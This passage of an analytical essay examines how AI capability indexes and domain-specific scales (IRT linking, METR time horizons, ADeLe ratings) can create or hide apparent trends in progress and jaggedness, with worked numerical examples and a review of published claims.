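Exam boards usually compare one year's students with the next by repeating a few questions of known difficulty in each year's exam. This works because the questions stay secret and the students are new. AI benchmark questions often leak into training data, so later models can answer repeated questions from memory, and the comparison would then overstate their ability. Running the same models on the old and new tests gives a steadier reference point, because a model with fixed weights does not change between tests.

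But the model also has to run under the same conditions. If the software that connects it to the test changes, it may score quite differently, and the difference will look like a change in the test's difficulty. Old models become useless as anchors once they score near zero on the newest tests, so each test version has to be linked to the one before, and the errors build up. With four versions there are three links, and if each has an independent standard error of 0.2, the last version's position relative to the first has a standard error of about 0.35.

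The replayed index is designed so that adding tests doesn't change earlier scores, so their stability is not evidence of accuracy. As a more useful check, the analyst rescored the same models using only the new tests. The analyst reports that the results stayed within 1%, whereas the published index scores moved by about 30% on average. These results are encouraging, but they are one person's work, and the code wasn't public when they came out. The replayed index also produces only one number per model.

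### What a single index hides

A model with an ability of 3 in mathematics and 1 in visual reasoning can get the same index score as one with an ability of 2 in both, so the index can't show whether models' abilities are becoming more even or less even.

The *residuals* of the fit, the differences between actual and predicted scores, recover some of the missing information. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models did better. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimising for different skills.

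Residuals show how models differ from each other, but they can miss a weakness that all models share. If every model is bad at visual reasoning, the fit assigns visual tests a high difficulty. Even a steadily growing gap can be absent from the residuals. In the example below, each test has a slope of 1. The maths test has a difficulty of 2.5 and the visual test 1.5.

| Model | Maths ability | Visual ability | Gap | Maths score | Visual score |
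|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18% | 38% |
| Second | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 2 | 82% | 62% |

Mathematics improves three times as fast as visual reasoning, but a single index can reproduce all six scores exactly. It places the three models at 1, 2 and 3, gives both tests a difficulty of 2, and gives the maths test a slope of 1.5 and the visual test a slope of 0.5. The growing gap then looks like a difference between the tests' slopes. We can't tell from the scores alone which description is right.

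Separate scales for each domain don't solve this by themselves. Epoch AI builds its domain scores by taking the difficulties and slopes from the general fit, then re-estimating each model's capability from one domain's benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scaling makes every domain rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Epoch AI therefore warns against using these scores to compare long-term progress between domains. The scores can still show a one-off jump, or a model family moving from below average to above average in a domain.

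This also limits what GPT-6 Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering can show. They mean that Astra is unusually strong in mathematics compared with the typical pattern among models, not that it is better at mathematics than at software engineering in absolute terms. If the typical pattern itself becomes more uneven over time, the domain scores will not reflect the change.

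### Why domain scales need a common reference

Each separately fitted scale has its own zero and unit, so the difference between abilities in two domains is not meaningful. In the example above, the visual abilities are 1, 1.5 and 2. Multiplying them by 3 and subtracting 2 gives 1, 2.5 and 4, the same as the maths abilities. If the visual test's difficulty is rescaled in the same way and its slope is divided by 3, the predicted scores stay the same but the growing gap disappears. Multiplying by 5 and subtracting 4 instead makes visual reasoning pull ahead of maths.

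Some comparisons hold whatever unit the scale uses, such as the finding that models gained twice as much in visual reasoning this year as last year. An analyst can therefore find that progress sped up in one domain and slowed down in another, which is useful for forecasting, but can't tell whether the first domain caught up with the second.

Adding more abilities to the fit doesn't help either. Researchers have since extended the index to four axes, but each axis still needs its own zero and unit. Comparing log-odds directly fixes the unit, but only by assuming that all tests have the same slope. A gap between domains is meaningful only if something outside the models' scores links the domains. The main candidates are how well people score, how long they take and how demanding the tasks are.

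### Tying domains to human scores

Google DeepMind's jaggedness index puts domains on one scale by measuring how many human standard deviations each raw score is from the human average. Using fitted abilities instead of raw scores would avoid the compression near a test's ceiling, but the unit would still depend on how much people differ in each domain. Nearly all adults read clocks about equally well, so a small shortfall there counts as many standard deviations, while the same shortfall might count as a fraction of one in advanced mathematics, where people differ enormously.

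Another option is to measure how rare a skill is. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define a task's level by the share *p* of the world's population that could do it:

level = −log_B(p)

With a base *B* of 10, one person in ten can do a task at level 1 and one in a hundred can do a task at level 2. If every domain uses the same base, the share of people who can do a task at a given level is the same in every domain.

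Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers started with existing human results from the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, the reasoning tests in ICAR and UK Biobank, and the ReliabilityBench questions. They then asked language models to estimate how the world's population would have scored, given who had taken each test.

To check this step, they had language models predict the results of all participants from those of a subgroup, such as women or younger people. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS. On TIMSS, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the real results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The language models' adjustments thus seem to have made the estimates worse on TIMSS, the more varied test, which casts doubt on the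 much larger extrapolation to the world population.

Tying the scale to human performance also stops working at the top. With a base of 10, a task at level 10 is one that fewer than one living person could do. Above that level, we can't use human results to measure how far apart two domains are, and in some fields the comparison becomes guesswork at much lower levels.

### Tying domains to human working time

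The length of time a task takes a person provides a unit with no upper limit in principle. METR's *time horizon* is built on it. METR pays skilled professionals to do its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which we can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln H − ln t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *β* is the slope, and *H* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This is the item response formula, except that a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its human time rather than an estimate from other models' scores.

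Time horizons in different domains have the same zero and the same unit, so their ratio is easy to interpret. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours in software and 15 minutes in visual work, and its successor has a horizon of 8 hours in software and 2 hours in visual work. The ratio has fallen from 16 to 4, so the domains have converged, even though the difference in hours has grown.

However, an hour of human work may not be equally hard for a model in every domain. Models have struggled to read clocks, which people do in seconds, while any computer can instantly multiply large numbers that would take a person a long time. Human time is an imperfect guide even within METR's mostly software-based tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if length fully captured difficulty, it would have had a roughly even chance on every task near that length. But on tasks of 90 minutes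 to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The gap between domains can also depend on the required success rate. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours in two domains, with a slope of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Its 80% horizon is then 1 hour in the first domain and 15 minutes in the second. Because the horizons are equal at 50% but differ by a factor of four at 80%, a claim about convergence should report both.

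Ho and colleagues found that capability, as measured by their index, explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each additional unit of capability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times longer. This gives the general index a more concrete meaning, but it doesn't put the domains on a common scale. That requires timing people in each domain on tasks long enough to challenge the best models. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differ. Human time is probably the best common scale available for tracking a gap between domains over several years, because its unit stays fixed when tests and models change.

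### Tying domains to rated demands

A third approach rates what each question requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a system that rates questions on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and its "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, with written descriptions and examples for every level.

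GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample. To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use the questions that rate no higher on any other scale and fit a logistic curve to the model's results. The model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge.

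Such a score doesn't depend on the mix of hard and easy questions. Llama got 62% of the selected natural-science questions right. If testers added hundreds of copies of the 699 hardest ones, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. The score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, so old scores don't change when new models arrive. If the ratings are accurate, ADeLe therefore deals with test replacement more directly than an index does.

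It is less clear whether ADeLe levels are also comparable across domains. A level of 4 means undergraduate knowledge on most of the knowledge scales, but this may not be as demanding as a 4 in attention. As a rule of thumb, the designers wanted success at each level to be about ten times rarer among people than at the level below. When Romero and colleagues checked this against their estimates for the world population, the factor was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. If a task were two levels higher, people who could do it would therefore be about 1,000 times rarer for volume and 26 times rarer for knowledge, but hardly any rarer for comprehension. These factors are only as reliable as the population estimates, but they differ so much that subtracting one domain's ADeLe level from another's is unsafe.

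The method may also make profiles look too even. Suppose a question requires level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, and a model has abilities of 6 and 1 in those domains. The model will probably fail because it is weak in natural science. But the question counts only towards formal science, where the demand is higher, so the failure lowers the model's score in its strong domain and doesn't affect its score in the weak one.

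A later analysis combined the 18 ADeLe scales into 10 groups and plotted the abilities of 21 models by release date. The best scores rose in every group, nearly always in a straight line, and none showed a plateau. This is some evidence against the idea that models have stopped improving in particular areas, at least on text-only questions. The analysis can't show whether the areas are converging, because the steps on different scales aren't equal. The scales also have no upper limit, and the best models have passed level 5, the highest level of any question in the set, so their scores are extrapolated from questions that they mostly get right.

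## Checking whether the common scale creates a trend of its own

Linking removes the sudden drop in scores when a harder test arrives, but the analyst has to assume where each test's ceiling lies and how its scores rise with ability. These assumptions are harder to see than the drop. If they fit old tests better than new ones, the scale produces a trend even if the models improve at a constant rate.

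### Ceilings that survive linking

Suppose 5% of a test's questions are faulty and no model can answer them correctly. On a test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a score of 94% implies an ability of 2.75 if the analyst assumes a ceiling of 100%, but 4.54 with the true ceiling of 95%.

Linking passes this error on to the next test. In the example below, each of four successive models is one unit more able than the one before. The old test has the 95% ceiling, but the analyst assumes 100%. The new test has no faulty questions and a difficulty of 4. Only the third model takes both tests.

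| Model | True ability | Old test | New test | Ability on the linked scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 83.7% | – | 1.63 |
| Second | 3 | 90.5% | – | 2.25 |
| Third | 4 | 93.3% | 50% | 2.63 |
| Fourth | 5 | – | 73% | 3.63 |

The gains on the linked scale are 0.62, 0.38 and 1.00. Progress was steady, but it seems to slow down and then speed up when the test changes. If this is the strong domain and the weak domain's tests are sound, the gap between the two domains seems to shrink until the test changes.

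Adding overlapping tests reduces the error, because sound tests give independent evidence about the same models. Ho and colleagues fitted curves that run from 0% to 100%, but acknowledged that faulty questions put the real ceiling of some benchmarks below 100%. Epoch AI's current index rescales scores to correct for this, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well the ceiling is estimated.

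### One curve shape for every test

The response curve also determines the size of one unit of ability. The fit behind Epoch AI's index lets difficulty and slope vary between benchmarks but gives every curve the same S-shape. On a test with a slope of 1, that shape makes a rise in score from 27% to 50% equal to one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% equal to two.

Scores alone can't confirm those distances, because they only put models in order. Suppose four models have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every test has a slope of 1. If we replace each ability and difficulty with its exponential, and set a model's odds of success to its new ability divided by the test's new difficulty, every predicted score stays the same, but the abilities become 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6. Progress is steady on the first scale but accelerates on the second, and no amount of extra data could show which scale is right.

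For example, under the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, a linear gain of 0.55 units a year on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon, which multiplies by about 7.6 each year.

The choice of a logistic curve determines how large a gain in ability each rise in score represents, but other curves fit the scores about as well. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two performed similarly in cross-validation. They differ most near the top and bottom of the score range. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% takes about as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 88%. On the straight line, it takes about a quarter as much.

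The unit also affects how two tests link. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared six models that had taken both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, differences between models were about the same size on both tests, with a ratio of 0.98. In percentage points, they were 1.31 times as large on MMLU-Pro. The log-odds ratio is imprecise because there were so few models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. MMLU-Pro also changed the content of the questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

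Costa found a clearer stretch between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, using seven models measured on both. A model with twice another's time horizon on version 1.0 had about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1. The revision alone would therefore make exponential growth look about 20% faster, though the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

Replacing one shared curve with another usually changes the details more than the broad trend, because a model near the ceiling of one test often scores near the middle of another. Letting each test have its own curve shape is more serious, because the analyst can then stretch or compress any part of the ability scale and adjust the curves to match, so only the order of the models is certain.

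There is good reason to doubt that all tests' curves have the same shape. Suppose each task in a test has 20 independent steps, the chance of passing each step follows a logistic curve, and one failed step ruins the task. Models with abilities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would complete 8%, 38%, 70% and 87% of the tasks. In log-odds, those gains are 2.0, 1.3 and 1.1, so an analyst who assumed a logistic curve for the whole test would see progress slowing down, even though ability rises by the same amount each time. Replacing short questions with long tasks may therefore change the shape of the curves as well as the difficulty of the tests.

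### Tests shaped by the models they measure

These errors do more harm because they are related to time. Designers build benchmarks to tell current and upcoming models apart, and users drop benchmarks that no longer do this. Tests and models therefore change together, which makes it hard to distinguish a trend in one from a trend in the other.

A critic of capability scales described in 2026 how this could mislead. Suppose progress is slowing, but each new test covers a narrower range of ability than the last. A small gain in ability then produces a large gain in score, so scores keep rising at the old pace. Scores could also rise steadily if progress were accelerating but each new test covered a wider range than the last.

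The slope parameter is supposed to distinguish these cases. A test with a narrow range gets a steep slope, so a given rise in score implies a smaller rise in ability. This works only if the tests share a curve shape and have enough models in common to connect them.

The content of tests can also change over time. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These are strengths of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. As such tests make up more of an index, its measure of "general capability" increasingly reflects reasoning, and reasoning models rise relative to older models. The index would then overstate how much reasoning models had improved in other areas.

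### The dispute over the 2024 acceleration

The critic suggests that this drift helps explain why AI progress appears to have accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues had looked for a change in how fast the best models were improving, and their fit placed it in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 units a year afterwards. This is 1.95 times as fast, just under their threshold for reporting an acceleration. However, when they ran their method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

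Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes a stronger case. It covers four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a given date and measured how well it predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the process.

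Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and WeirdML showed none. Two straight lines best described the trend in each of those three, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The main conclusions held under four ways of selecting the data, such as using only record-setting models or only major numbered releases.

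This method is good at choosing a curve for an existing series, but it can't show whether the unit stays the same throughout the series. If newer tests stretch the scale, they stretch both the data used for fitting and the later data used for checking. The four ways of selecting data don't address this either, because they change which models are included but not how the tests measure them.

The critic's evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have, on average, about 1.5 times the fitted discrimination of older ones, or about twice as much without the statistical penalty that discourages extreme slopes. The critic expected such a difference if newer tests favour the strengths of newer models. But newer tests could also have steeper slopes because they are better made or because their questions are closer together in difficulty. The fit already allows for steeper slopes, so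 the difference alone doesn't show that the acceleration is an artifact.

If newer tests are really twice as steep as older ones but the penalty makes the fit treat them as only 1.5 times as steep, the fit overstates gains on the newer tests by about a third. By this rough calculation, correcting the error would reduce an acceleration of 1.95 times to about 1.5 times. The true correction could be smaller, because slopes estimated without a penalty are unreliable when a test has few results.

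Agreement between the three measures is less convincing because they share a weakness. METR's task set combines short, single actions with much longer software tasks. The critic found that the acceleration begins at about the point where models have solved most of the short tasks and start to improve on the long ones. If success on the long tasks rises more steeply with ability, steady progress would appear to speed up at that point.

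An odd result supports the idea that the two kinds of task have different slopes. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits a single curve to all the tasks, and without the unexpected failures on easy tasks, the curve becomes steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

The mathematics index may have the same problem. Only one of its main benchmarks, MATH Level 5, predates 2024, and the critic puts that benchmark's discrimination 30% to 40% below that of the others. WeirdML is a single test with relatively low discrimination, so the lack of acceleration there fits the critic's explanation.

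Epoch AI offers another explanation for the WeirdML result. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. It notes that its other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. The acceleration may therefore not extend to domains where answers are harder to check.

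In an online exchange, a commenter asked the critic what evidence would settle the question, and suggested refitting the index with other response curves or with only benchmarks older than the model. The critic expected the acceleration to survive different curves and to weaken only mildly with the older benchmarks. The critic would not treat those results as confirmation, but if the acceleration disappeared, would count that as much stronger evidence against it.

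That asymmetry is reasonable up to a point. A claim deserves at least a little more confidence if it survives a refit that could have seriously undermined it. The acceleration in mathematics and programming is probably real, since even the critic expects it to survive most refits, but its size is much less certain.

### When there are too few models

Even if the tests do share a curve shape, the estimates can be poor. Item response theory comes from human testing, where thousands of people may answer a few hundred questions. AI evaluations usually have far more questions than models, and the models' abilities often cluster because developers release several similar versions.

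Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated these conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They used question characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks to generate artificial results under three common item response models. They then compared four estimation methods, including a neural network and marginal maximum likelihood, which is standard in human testing. Across 18,000 conditions, they checked whether each method could handle the data and how well it recovered the rankings, the predicted performance and the question characteristics.

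The classical methods could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable model rankings and estimates of question characteristics when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. The artificial data came from standard item response models, so real tests with unusual curve shapes may cause further errors. The study concerns individual questions, so its results apply only indirectly to an index fitted to whole benchmarks.

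A fitted scale can get the distances between models badly wrong even when it ranks them almost correctly. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted a model with separate difficulties and slopes to results from just 15 language models. The fit failed to converge and gave ability estimates from −15.9 to 11.1, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with the reference ranking. A simpler fit with equal slopes converged and preserved the ranking perfectly. Any measure of spread from the failed fit would be meaningless, but an analyst who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

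With enough data, the estimates can be very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used results from 1,000 open-weights models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. When the researchers split the models into two random groups of 500 and estimated the questions' difficulties separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. But many of the models were near-duplicates, and all 1,000 covered only 50 combinations of base family and size. Stable estimates also don't prove that the unit is right, because both sets of estimates relied on the same assumed curve.

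### The same problem in school testing

Education researchers met this problem long before AI researchers did. They follow children through school using *vertical scaling*, which links tests for successive grades on one scale. Depending on the scaling method, pupils' scores can appear to spread out or draw together as the pupils get older. A fall in spread caused by the method is called *scale shrinkage*, and in a capability profile it would look like convergence.

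Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, showed that the choice of scale can determine whether a gap grows. Their example is a perfect test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order. Children who have mastered none, one, two or all three skills are at levels *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* respectively. At the start, two black pupils are at *a* and *c*, and two white pupils are at *b* and *c*. A year later, every pupil has moved up one level.

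If the levels are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gap between the group averages stays the same. But the test does not establish that the steps are equal. If *b* and *c* are almost the same level of achievement, the gap falls from about 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If *a* and *b* are almost the same, and so are *c* and *d*, the gap grows from zero to 1.15. All three scales keep the pupils in the same order.

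Bond and Lang then used real data from a national survey of American pupils. The gap in reading scores rose from 0.4 standard deviations at the start of kindergarten to about 0.75 near the end of third grade. The survey used item response theory, but that doesn't determine the scale's unit. Bond and Lang explain that any strictly increasing transformation of ability fits the answers equally well if the response curve changes to match.

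To see how much this mattered, they searched for order-preserving scales that made the gap grow as much or as little as possible. Without further restrictions on the scales, they could conclude only that the gap had grown by between 0 and 0.6 standard deviations. In a second survey, plausible changes of scale reversed the growth. They judged that all the growth up to first grade, and some of the later growth, probably came from scaling decisions.

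Some scales may still be more useful than others, despite these results. Bond and Lang also chose scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. On most of these, the gap grew little up to first grade but had clearly widened by third grade, though on one it didn't grow at all over the whole period. In later work, they tied test scores to adult outcomes, which play the same role there as human working time does for AI domains.

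### From a trend in level to a trend in spread

The dispute over 2024 is about how fast models improve overall, not how uneven they are. Its implications for capability profiles are an inference, supported by the school results on gaps between groups.

A scale that exaggerates progress at the top also exaggerates gaps there. Suppose a scale counts each unit of ability above 1 as 1.5 units. A strong domain starts at 1 and a weak one at 0, and both gain 2 units. The true gap is still 1, but the scale puts the domains at 4 and 2.5, so the gap seems to have grown from 1 to 1.5. A scale that compresses the top would make the same gap appear to shrink.

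Spread is also more sensitive than the average to errors that affect only one domain. If two domains are at 5 and 4, overstating the first by 10% raises the average by less than 6% but raises the gap by 50%. Such errors are likely, because strong domains tend to get new tests sooner. If a fit understates the slopes of new tests, it will exaggerate progress in the strong domain first, and jaggedness will appear to grow.

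When only one domain improves, the direction of change in the gap is the same on any scale that keeps scores in order. The strong domain's lead grows if that domain improves and shrinks if the weak one does. When both improve, as they usually do, the direction can depend on the scale. On the capped AGI definition, mathematics improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5 while long-term memory storage stayed at zero, so the gap between them widened on any such scale, unless memory improved in ways that its score of zero didn't reflect.

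### Refits to run

To test a claimed trend, an analyst can change one assumption at a time, refit the scale, and recompute the spread at each date. Ability units may differ between refits, so the trend's direction is easier to compare than its size.

The clipped straight line is a simple alternative to the logistic curve, and an asymmetric curve is worth trying for tests with many steps. Each should replace the logistic curve for all tests in one refit. In another, it should replace the curve only for newer tests or only for one domain, because changing every curve at once doesn't test whether the tests share a shape. If a slightly different shape fits the scores equally well but reverses the trend, the data don't establish the trend's direction.

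One refit leaves out, for each model, the benchmarks released after it, since their designers may have chosen questions with that model's strengths or failures in mind. However, older tests are more likely to be at their ceiling and to have leaked into training data. If the trend fades in this refit, it may have come from how the newer tests were designed, or the remaining tests may be too easy to show it. The analyst should therefore check how many scores still lie in the middle of the range.

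The analyst can estimate a ceiling for each test as part of the fit, instead of fixing every ceiling at 100%. This requires several strong models whose abilities are also known from other tests. Without them, the analyst can't distinguish a low ceiling from a lack of progress. If a test has been audited, the analyst can use the audit's estimate to limit the range of ceilings allowed in the fit.

Giving every test the same slope, or discrimination, makes the unit of ability easier to interpret, but it introduces errors when the tests' slopes actually differ. Even after Epoch AI added a penalty to its mathematics index, it allowed 95% of question slopes to vary within a factor of 10 of the median. It is safer to select, in each domain, tests with similar slopes from before and after the suspected change. Few tests may qualify, so a trend could disappear simply because there is too little data.

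The small number of shared models limits all these refits. Costa estimates that, with the noise seen in the MMLU and METR comparisons, detecting a 10% stretch between two tests would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both. Those comparisons had six and seven, so they could detect only stretches of about 25% or more with reasonable reliability.

Simulated data can show how often the procedure produces a trend in unevenness when there is none. The analyst generates scores for models whose abilities in different domains stay a fixed distance apart, keeps the same tests and missing results as the real data, and fits the scale as before. If trends as large as the observed one often appear in these simulations, the observed trend is weak evidence of a change in the models. The simulations should include faulty questions and unequal curve shapes, because data generated from the fitted statistical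 model alone can't reveal errors in its assumptions.

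## Judging published claims of convergence and jaggedness

Published claims about unevenness rarely come with refits or simulated data, but an analyst can check most of them against figures that are public. A claim is "undecided" if the data fit both an artifact and a real change.

### Charts with human performance set to 100%

A chart in Stanford HAI's AI Index shows the best AI score on each benchmark as a percentage of a human score. Each benchmark stands for a domain, such as image classification or competition mathematics. The lines start below 100% and then cluster near or a little above it, which makes AI look about equally good at very different things.

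Much of the bunching comes from the formula. If people score *h* on a test with a ceiling of 100%, no model's line can rise above 100% / *h*. The table below applies the formula to GPQA Diamond (science questions), ClockBench (reading clocks) and OSWorld (computer tasks done with a mouse and keyboard). The human score for OSWorld comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which takes it from the benchmark's original paper.

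| Test | Best model score | Human score | Model relative to people | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 81.2% | 117% | 123% |
| OSWorld | 66% | 72.4% | 91% | 138% |
| ClockBench | 50.1% | 90.1% | 56% | 111% |

The science line can rise by less than 7 more points on such a chart, however much models improve. If the OSWorld score passes about 89%, the computer-use line will overtake the science line, even if models have become far better at science in the meantime. Perfect scores on all three tests would still leave the lines up to 27 points apart, because people find some of the tests harder than others. The Gemini jaggedness index has the same flaw.

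The height of a line also depends on which people took the test. Another published expert score for GPQA Diamond is 65%, which would put the model at 146% instead of 117%. The lines mix results from different models, so they don't form a capability profile of any one model. The bunching is therefore mostly an artifact, although many individual rises to human level are real.

The 2026 edition also contrasts fast gains with a persistent weakness. The best OSWorld score rose from 12% to about 66%, or 2.7 in log-odds. Both scores are far enough from 0% and 100% that floor and ceiling effects can't explain a rise that large. The benchmark's maintainers repaired many tasks in 2025, so both scores should ideally come from the same version, but the gain is almost certainly real. The improvement may still be narrower than the term "computer use" suggests. METR notes that OSWorld's designers traced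 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so better clicking alone could have raised the score a great deal.

The example of a stubborn weakness is clock reading. The top model does read clocks worse than people, but a single score can't show that the gap has persisted without earlier results on the same clocks. Epoch AI also suspects, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, that benchmarks on which top models do badly tend to attract attention, so a test that became famous for a low score is a poor guide to how common such weaknesses are.

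### Correlations between benchmarks

Other claims concern whether models that do better on one kind of task also tend to do better on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. This agreement is one reason Epoch AI summarises capability in a single index.

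A high correlation between two tests is compatible with any amount of jaggedness. If every model scored exactly 40 points higher in mathematics than in visual reasoning, the two tests would correlate perfectly, and every model's profile would be very uneven. The correlation also depends on which models the analyst includes, so a change over time is hard to interpret.

Suppose each test result is the sum of a general ability and an independent part specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then:

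correlation = G² / (G² + S²)

Here *G* is the standard deviation of general ability among the models, and *S* is the standard deviation of the specific part, which we assume is the same for both tests. If *G* is 2 and *S* is 1, the correlation is 0.8. If the analyst keeps only the leading models, and their general ability has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation falls to 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it falls to 0.2. The abilities look less related, although no model has changed. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*.

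A ceiling compresses the range of scores even if the models stay the same. Chance errors also shrink near the ceiling, but more slowly, so the correlation between tests falls. For example, two 500-question tests might measure the same ability, with a slope of 1, in a group of models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 0.5. The tests would correlate at about 0.97 if the typical score were 50%, but at only about 0.71 if it were 98%. An analyst who saw the lower correlation might conclude that the tests measure partly different things.

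Saturation can make domains look more equal and less related at the same time. From the same saturated tests, one analyst could report that domains are converging because the gaps between scores have shrunk, and another that abilities are separating because the correlations have weakened.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In the 1920s, Charles Spearman reported that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people, a pattern he called the law of diminishing returns. It could mean that more able people have more specialised abilities. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns: A Statistical Artifact?*, examined another explanation. When a test is too easy, able people's scores pile up near the maximum, and this lopsided distribution can produce Spearman's pattern even if abilities are equally related at every level. Easy benchmarks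 could weaken correlations among leading AI models in the same way, so anyone who reports weaker correlations has to rule this out.

The range of models in Epoch AI's data probably has the larger effect, and it raises the correlations. Epoch AI notes that its results for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from those of other tests.

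Using ranks instead of scores is sensible because a curved relationship between score and ability doesn't change the order of the models. But ranks can't recover the order of models tied at the ceiling. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common, and with five, even a rank correlation of 0.9 isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is therefore weak evidence that the categories correspond to separate abilities.

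Over several years, models that do better on one benchmark have tended to do better on others. But it is unclear how closely abilities are related among today's leading models.

#### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI looked for additional dimensions with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that account for most of the differences between models. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI converted the known scores to log-odds and estimated missing ones from the five most similar models.

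The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. The second component was only borderline larger than those from random data. Computer use and other agentic tests had positive weights in it, while FrontierMath Tier 4 and two visual tests had negative ones. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

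The age of the models probably doesn't explain this second component, because the Claude models at one end run from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the OpenAI models at the other end include both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Missing data are a bigger concern, because filling in a model's missing scores from those of similar models probably makes the results look more orderly than they are, which favours one large component. A floor may also have affected the weights. FrontierMath Tier 4 had the smallest weight listed for general capability (0.19), perhaps because most models still scored near zero on it. A test can't correlate strongly with others when nearly every model fails it.

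If the general component is real, it has two possible causes. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability drives results on very different tasks, and a "contingent" one, in which each ability needs separate work but developers do all the work at once. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. The difference matters for forecasts because in the deep world progress in one domain brings progress in the others, while in the contingent world a weak domain catches up only if developers invest in it.

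Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that developers hadn't trained for, but this is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. It is still undecided whether Claudiness is a separate dimension and what causes the general dimension.

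### Time horizons in different domains

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across domains. It took existing results from nine benchmarks and added the chance of guessing correctly, *c*, to its usual formula:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(H / t)))

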